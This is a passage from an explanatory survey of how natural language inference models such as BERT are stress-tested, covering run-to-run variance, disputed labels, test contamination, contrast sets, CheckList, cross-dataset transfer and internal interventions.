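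MultiNLI's training data is the best explanation for BERT's failure on passives, and few failures in this literature have such thorough evidence behind them. All 100 copies of BERT failed on passives, so the failure wasn't due to luck. BERT is able to learn them, since it did very well on HANS after training on all 30 templates. Faulty labels are an unlikely cause, because three linguists agreed with 97% of HANS's labels.

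McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many solutions that fit MultiNLI equally well, and that which one a copy reaches depends on chance. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They found that, among the same 100 copies, those that relied on shared words and those that used syntax occupied separate "basins", regions of possible weights with low training error. Further small adjustments would therefore be unlikely to move a copy from one group to the other.

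Variation between runs also affects the 2018 tests. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several networks ten times each. The standard deviation of BERT's accuracy was 0.2 points on MultiNLI, 0.4 on Breaking NLI, 0.9 on the antonym test and 3.8 on the numbers test. If the scores are normally distributed, two identically trained copies would differ by more than five points on the numbers test about a third of the time. A ranking based on one run of each network is therefore unreliable on that test.

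The number of items offers no protection. Let *C*ᵢ be 1 if a copy gets item *i* right and 0 if not. For a test of *N* items, the variance of the accuracy is

Var(Acc) = (1/*N*²) Σᵢ Var(*C*ᵢ) + (2/*N*²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ)

The first term comes from items that individually flip between right and wrong across runs, and it shrinks as the test grows. The second comes from items that flip together. On the numbers test, the first term alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.33 points, and the second alone 3.74. A few rules produced all 7,596 pairs, so a copy of the model tends to get whole blocks of them right or wrong, and a thousand items from one template can behave almost like a single item.

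Choosing a better copy is also difficult. Zhou and colleagues found that during training, scores on ordinary test sets rose and fell together, with correlations above 0.95, but had little relation to scores on the numbers and word overlap tests. When they used part of the numbers test to choose the best stage of training, BERT's mean score rose from 41% to 48%, but the copies still varied a lot.

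### When the "right" answer is disputable

A failure may also mean that the test is wrong. Some of the automatic antonym swaps don't create a contradiction, and many of Breaking NLI's labels depend on SNLI's same-scene convention.

The usual reply is that people checked the labels, and such checks do limit how much of a low score wrong labels can explain. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong and a model's measured accuracy is *a*, its true accuracy is at most *a* + *e*. Its true accuracy reaches that limit only if the model answered every mislabelled item correctly and was marked wrong each time. The table takes *e* from the human results for the two tests.

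| | Measured accuracy (%) | Doubtful labels (%) | Highest possible true accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, RiverCorners | 36.4 | 14 | 50 |
| Antonyms, BERT | 56.1 | 14 | 70 |
| Breaking NLI, ESIM | 65.6 | 6 | 72 |
| Breaking NLI, BERT large | 94.2 | 6 | 100 |

Doubtful labels therefore can't explain the failures of the 2018 networks, but they could explain all of BERT's remaining errors on Breaking NLI. The limits are approximate. Naik and colleagues checked only 100 antonym pairs, so the true share of bad labels could plausibly be as high as 21%, which would raise BERT's limit on the antonym test to 77%.

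The result of a human check also depends on who does the checking. On HANS, the three linguists agreed with 97% of the labels and crowd workers with 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues had discarded 105 of 200 workers for failing simple control questions. The workers were about equally accurate whether or not the hypothesis followed (75% and 77%), so they weren't making the networks' mistake. A majority vote can also hide real disagreement. Schlegel and colleagues cite Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's argument that a single fixed label doesn't represent how uncertain people are about an item.

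Ordinary test sets also contain questionable labels. All 100 copies of BERT missed the same 526 of 9,815 MultiNLI pairs. In one of these pairs, the premise states that 58% of a company's hospital beds are empty, and the hypothesis adds "said the report". The official label is entailment, although the premise mentions no report.

HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into "no entailment", which avoids disputes over which of the two labels applies. For example, "The judge helped the actor" does not entail "The actor helped the judge", whether or not the actor did help.

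When a test keeps all three labels, the kind of error often shows whether a model is wrong or only departs from the labelling convention. On Breaking NLI, ESIM labelled most of the contradictions it missed "entailment", which is wrong on any reading of the sentences. Rozen and colleagues' dative examples count "The allies have promised to lend Italy" as contradicting a promise to lend land to Italy. That label is debatable, but BERT's usual answer, "entailment", is also wrong on any reading. GPT's errors are harder to interpret because it labelled most of the contradictions it missed "neutral", as a person who rejects SNLI's convention would.

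## What does a high score show about a model?

A high stress-test score shows that a model answers those items correctly, but not that it uses the intended reasoning. In one experiment, BERT got 94% of pairs right when the two sentences differed only in a broader or narrower noun, but 2% when that noun came after "not". Anyone who had run only the test without "not" would have overestimated BERT. A model can also pass because it trained on the test's pattern or on the test itself, or because the test covers very little. Low scores can also mislead when researchers cite old models' failures as if they applied to new ones.

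### An incomplete rule can pass

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built MoNLI, a set of 2,678 sentence pairs, from SNLI sentences. They replaced a noun with a broader or narrower term from WordNet and paired the two sentences in both orders, one an entailment and the other neutral. In 1,202 of the pairs, the noun comes after "not", which reverses the direction of entailment, so "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers".

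| Accuracy after training on SNLI (%) | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 |

BERT's 94.4% is good evidence that it can tell which of two nouns is broader. Breaking NLI could hardly test this, because only 32 of its pairs have entailment in one direction but not the other. But BERT applies this knowledge to negated sentences as if "not" were absent. A model that ignored "not" completely would get a negated pair wrong whenever it got the plain version right, so it would score about 6% on negated pairs.

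SNLI gives a model little training in the difference, since only 38 of its examples have a negation in both sentences. MultiNLI has about 18,000 such examples, but adding them to the training data hardly changed the results, perhaps because few of them require this kind of inference.

Schlegel and colleagues point out that a dataset can contain shortcuts even if a hypothesis-only classifier does no better than guessing. Word overlap, for example, depends on both sentences, so such a classifier cannot detect it.

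### Training on the pattern, and testing on few words

Geiger and colleagues then trained the networks on some of the pairs with "not" and tested them on pairs with other nouns. ESIM's score rose to 96.2%, but its SNLI score fell from 87.9% to 56.9%. The new training data contained no contradictions, so ESIM may have stopped answering "contradiction". If it lost all its correct "contradiction" answers and nothing else, it would score about 59% on SNLI.

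BERT reached 90.0% and kept its SNLI score, which looks much more like success. There are still reasons for caution:

- The nouns held back for testing occur in only 200 pairs, and 152 of those involve "dog" or "building".
- ESIM scored 98.0% with GloVe vectors and no SNLI training at all, so a network can pass this test without being able to do NLI in general.
- The published results give no score on the pairs without "not" after this training. A network that had learned to reverse the relation everywhere would have done just as well. BERT's steady SNLI score makes this unlikely in its case, because many SNLI entailments replace a word with a broader one.

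Testing a model on new nouns is still a stronger check than reusing the training items. For instance, Naik and colleagues' BiLSTM learned to ignore one tautology but not another.

Even a varied lexical test covers only a small part of inference. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist sorted 3,200 pairs from *Adversarial NLI* into 40 types of inference, allowing several types per pair. A "basic" group of types includes broader and narrower terms, negation, comparisons, conjunctions and idioms. This whole group mattered for 31% of the pairs in the dataset's first round and 50% in its third. Outside facts or judgements of plausibility mattered for about 60% of the pairs in every round.

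### Are the test items in the training data?

Language models learn from text from the web, where many test sets are freely available. If a test set gets into the training text, which researchers call contamination, a model may reproduce memorised answers. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes exposure to a test's text alone from exposure to both text and answers. The difference matters for NLI because most premises come from captions, articles or books that predate the test.

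The most direct check is to search the training data for word sequences from the test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes an early version that compared scores on full test sets with scores on cleaned ones. In a later version, researchers calculate what share of each item consists of eight-token sequences that also occur in the training data. They call an item contaminated if the share exceeds a threshold, and estimate the effect as

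gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on uncontaminated items

The share of contaminated test items poorly predicts how much contamination raises a model's score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 52% contamination on Natural Questions, a question-answering test, with virtually no effect on the score. On PIQA and HellaSwag, both the contamination and the score gain were high.

In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) applied this check to NLI. They trained two models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so they knew exactly what the training data contained.

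| Test set | Contaminated items | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | Almost none | None |
| SNLI, MultiNLI | Large parts at low thresholds | Virtually none |
| *Adversarial NLI* | Nearly all at low thresholds | Unclear at the lowest threshold, because too few uncontaminated items remain |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't explain high NLI scores. The smaller model adds little support because it never scored above chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS, so it had no high score to explain. The larger model is more informative, but the contamination check can still miss short sentences, since a hypothesis such as "Some men are playing a sport" has too few words to match on its own.

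*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) supports the view that the matches come mostly from source texts. It searched the training data of OLMo, an open model, and found the premises of 72% of the items in the first round of *Adversarial NLI* and 21% of those in MultiNLI. It found long hypotheses, which crowd workers wrote for the datasets, for only 1 to 4% of items.

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, and as *WinoWhat* (2025) notes, a search can also miss rephrased items. They have to test the model's behaviour instead:

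- **Completion.** The researcher supplies part of an item and checks whether the model reproduces the rest. In an example from *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023), GPT-4 completed an item from WNLI, a small NLI set, word for word when the prompt named the dataset, but not when it didn't.
- **Recognition.** The model has to pick the original item from among rewritten versions. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) describes such a test with 100 XNLI items per language, which suggested high contamination for GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2.
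- **Order.** A model that has memorised a test file should prefer the items or answer choices in their published order. *Lost in the Logic* (2024) applies this idea to law-school admission questions and finds no strong effect.

The XNLI result doesn't contradict Madaan and colleagues, because it concerns other models and measures recognition, not higher scores. It is also uncertain, because the models did the rewriting themselves, and some bad rewriting may explain why the measured contamination differed greatly between languages.

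None of these studies checked Breaking NLI or Naik and colleagues' tests. Test builders can make future checks easier by adding a unique string of characters to their files, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains. Developers can then filter out pages that contain the string, and anyone can check whether a model reproduces it.

### Credit for whole groups

A model that relies on a shortcut will usually get some of a group of near-identical items right and others wrong. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives credit only when a model gets the whole group right. To build a group, experts take an item from an existing test set and make small changes that usually alter the correct answer. They don't consult a model, so that the new items don't just reflect one model's weaknesses. Writing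 a thousand items takes about a week's work for most datasets.

A group consists of an original item *x* and its contrast set *C*(*x*), and it counts as correct only if the model is right on every item in it.

An invented example shows how far this score can differ from ordinary accuracy. Suppose that a test has 100 groups of five items, and a model gets 450 of the 500 items right. One group has the premise "A man is walking a poodle" and these hypotheses:

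- A man is walking a dog. (entailment)
- A man is walking an animal. (entailment)
- A man is walking a white poodle. (neutral)
- A man is walking a beagle. (contradiction)
- A man is not walking a dog. (contradiction)

If 50 of the 100 groups each contain one hypothesis with "not", a model whose only fault is ignoring "not" makes one error in each of those 50 groups. Another model could also make 50 errors but have them distributed differently across the groups.

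| Where the 50 errors fall | Items right | Groups right |
|---|---|---|
| All five items in each of 10 groups | 90% | 90% |
| At random | 90% | 0.9⁵ = 59% |
| One item in each of 50 groups | 90% | 50% |

With ten items per group and one error in each, 90% accuracy on items would mean that no group was right.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, none of them SNLI or MultiNLI. Four of their results are below, all for models that were the best or close to the best at the time.

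| Score (%) | Original items | Changed items | Whole groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP (questions that need arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| English grammar (what does a phrase belong to?) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

In the grammar test, "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders". If the phrase were replaced by "with great urgency", the new phrase would belong to "demanded". Choosing at random between the two words would get both sentences right 25% of the time. The parser got both right 17.3% of the time, which suggests that it usually attached the phrase to the same word, whatever followed the preposition.

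Larger groups are harder to get entirely right, so a group score is only meaningful when compared with a human score for groups of the same size. Gardner and colleagues tested people only on single items. On IMDb, people got 94.3% of the original reviews and 93.9% of the changed ones right. They must therefore have got both reviews right in between 88% and 94% of the pairs, well above the model's 77.8%.

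Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing one shows that a model has not learned the right distinction, but passing one cannot confirm that it has, because nobody can write every possible variation.

### CheckList

CheckList, a method and software tool from Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, addresses narrow coverage. Testers list the abilities that a task needs, such as handling synonyms, negation or typos, and try to write three kinds of test for each:

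- A **minimum-functionality test** consists of many simple sentences with known answers, such as "I didn't love the food", which a program makes from a template.
- An **invariance test** makes a harmless change, such as a typo or a different place name.
- A **directional test** makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint shouldn't make a model judge it more positive.

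Invariance and directional tests compare two of the model's own answers, so testers can use real text that nobody has labelled.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well BERT and RoBERTa judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Both models had scored about 91% on the ordinary test.

| Failure rate (%) | Correct answer | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| become more vocal / become more outspoken | Same | 22.8 | 39.2 |
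| become more optimistic / become less pessimistic | Same | 69.4 | 100.0 |
| a biased person / a person who is not biased | Different | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| a positive person / a person who is not negative | Same | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| One pair of letters swapped in a question | Unchanged | 18.2 | 12.0 |

RoBERTa's perfect result on "biased" is weak evidence that it understands negation, because the next row suggests that it mostly answers "different" when one of the questions contains "not". Each of these template tests has the same correct answer for every example, so a pass means little without a matching test that has the opposite answer.

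In a trial, 18 people each spent two hours testing BERT on this task. Those with CheckList's list of abilities and templates found an average of 6.2 serious faults, while those without them found 2.2. Ribeiro and colleagues still warn that passing simple fairness tests doesn't show that a model is fair, and the same is true of the other abilities.

### Testing on another dataset

A shortcut that works on one dataset may fail on another. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) trained six networks on SNLI or MultiNLI and tested them on both. They also used SICK, a dataset that a program built from captions.

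| Test set | Training set | ESIM | KIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 66.4 | 68.5 | 80.4 |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 76.8 | 77.3 | 84.0 |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 59.2 | 61.7 | 75.5 |
| SICK | SNLI | 54.3 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| SICK | MultiNLI | 47.9 | 50.9 | 55.0 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 24.9 points when a network was tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. This drop reflects both the mismatch between training and test data and differences in difficulty between the test sets. BERT trained on SNLI lost 14.9 points on MultiNLI, but MultiNLI is harder even for BERT trained on it. Comparing two copies of BERT on the same test isolates the effect of the training data. On MultiNLI, the copy trained on SNLI scored 8.5 points lower than the copy trained on MultiNLI, and on SNLI the gap was 10.0 points in the other direction.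 For ESIM, both gaps were about twice as large.

KIM's WordNet knowledge had put it 18 points ahead of ESIM on Breaking NLI, but it led by only 1.5 to 3 points here.

Transfer between SNLI and MultiNLI is still a fairly easy test, because crowd workers left similar cues in both. SICK doesn't share that origin, but models' low scores on it are hard to interpret. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis noticed that SICK seems to define contradiction more narrowly, so some "errors" may be correct under SNLI's definition.

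### Testing what happens inside the model

All these tests compare inputs with outputs. Geiger and colleagues also examined whether BERT, after its training on "not", works internally like a simple rule that solves MoNLI:

1. Find which of the two nouns is broader.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the relation.
3. Give the result as the answer.

They first trained small classifiers to detect the relation between the nouns from BERT's internal vectors. The classifiers succeeded at 34 of the 36 places they examined. But information can be present in a vector without affecting the answer, so they also swapped vectors between inputs.

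Suppose BERT correctly answers "entailment" for "not holding plants" and "not holding flowers", where the hypothesis has the narrower noun. The researchers run BERT on another pair whose hypothesis has the broader noun, such as "poodle" and "dog", and copy one vector from that run into the first. If the vector carries the relation, BERT should now treat the plants pair as if its hypothesis had the broader noun. Because of "not", its answer should change to "neutral". For any two pairs *i* and *j*, the prediction is

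BERT's answer to *i* with the vector from *j* = the rule's answer to *i* with the relation from *j*

Geiger and colleagues tried about seven million such swaps, one for every combination of two MoNLI pairs. They always swapped the vector for the hypothesis's noun in the third of BERT's twelve layers, which had looked most promising in a smaller trial. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 pairs within which every swap had the predicted result. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 pairs would be below 10⁻⁸.

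This is much better evidence than a high score is that BERT uses the relation between the nouns, at least for some words. But the largest group makes up less than 4% of MoNLI and includes only 13 of the dataset's 69 narrower terms. The experiment can't show whether BERT handles the other pairs in the same way elsewhere in the network or in a different way.

### When old failures make new models look worse

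Samuel Bowman, who had led the work on SNLI, argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that researchers often describe current models as less capable than they are. His main example is Jia and Liang's reading test, which adds a distracting sentence to the passage. Later papers cited it as evidence about "current" systems, although the systems it tested predate pretrained models such as BERT. On the harder version of the test, the best system of 2017 lost 42 F1 points, BERT lost 23, and XLNet, from 2019, lost 20.

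Analyses of pretrained models often lag behind the newest models. Bowman sampled ten such papers from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. Yet on one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa reached 96%.

He also objects to reading scores on sets like *Adversarial NLI* as measures of ability. If people keep only the items that a model gets wrong, that model scores zero, however good it is. Since careful people sometimes disagree with the majority label, someone could also build a set on which a careful person scored zero.

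Disputed labels can make a model look worse on ordinary tests as well. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI answers marked as errors for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, and found some ambiguity in every one.

Bowman thinks that such underclaiming makes researchers less credible to the companies whose systems they criticise and leaves society less prepared for the harm that more capable systems could do.

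Parts of this argument have good replies, and Bowman accepts some of them. Exaggerated claims of success are still harmful, careful analysis takes time, and an older model lets researchers reproduce earlier effects. An old failure may also persist in a milder form. For example, XLNet's 20-point loss was still large, and typos still lowered GPT-5.4's scores in 2026. Researchers therefore have good reason to retest new models, but not to assume that they fail as the old ones did.

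Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. He doesn't propose this rule for successes, because developers usually repeat them with each new model. Contamination is a reason to apply the rule to successes too, since a newer model may succeed because its training data included test items.

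A stress-test report also needs to specify the training data and, where relevant, the noise rate. For instance, Belinkov and Bisk's near-zero BLEU score is misleading unless readers know that it came from a 2017 system trained on clean text and tested on text with a typo in every word.

For models that answer from a prompt, the report should also state how many worked examples the prompt contained. The Llama and Mistral models that Madaan and colleagues tested did badly on four of five NLI sets when the prompt contained no examples. Adding one example raised accuracy significantly, and the improvement levelled off at around ten.
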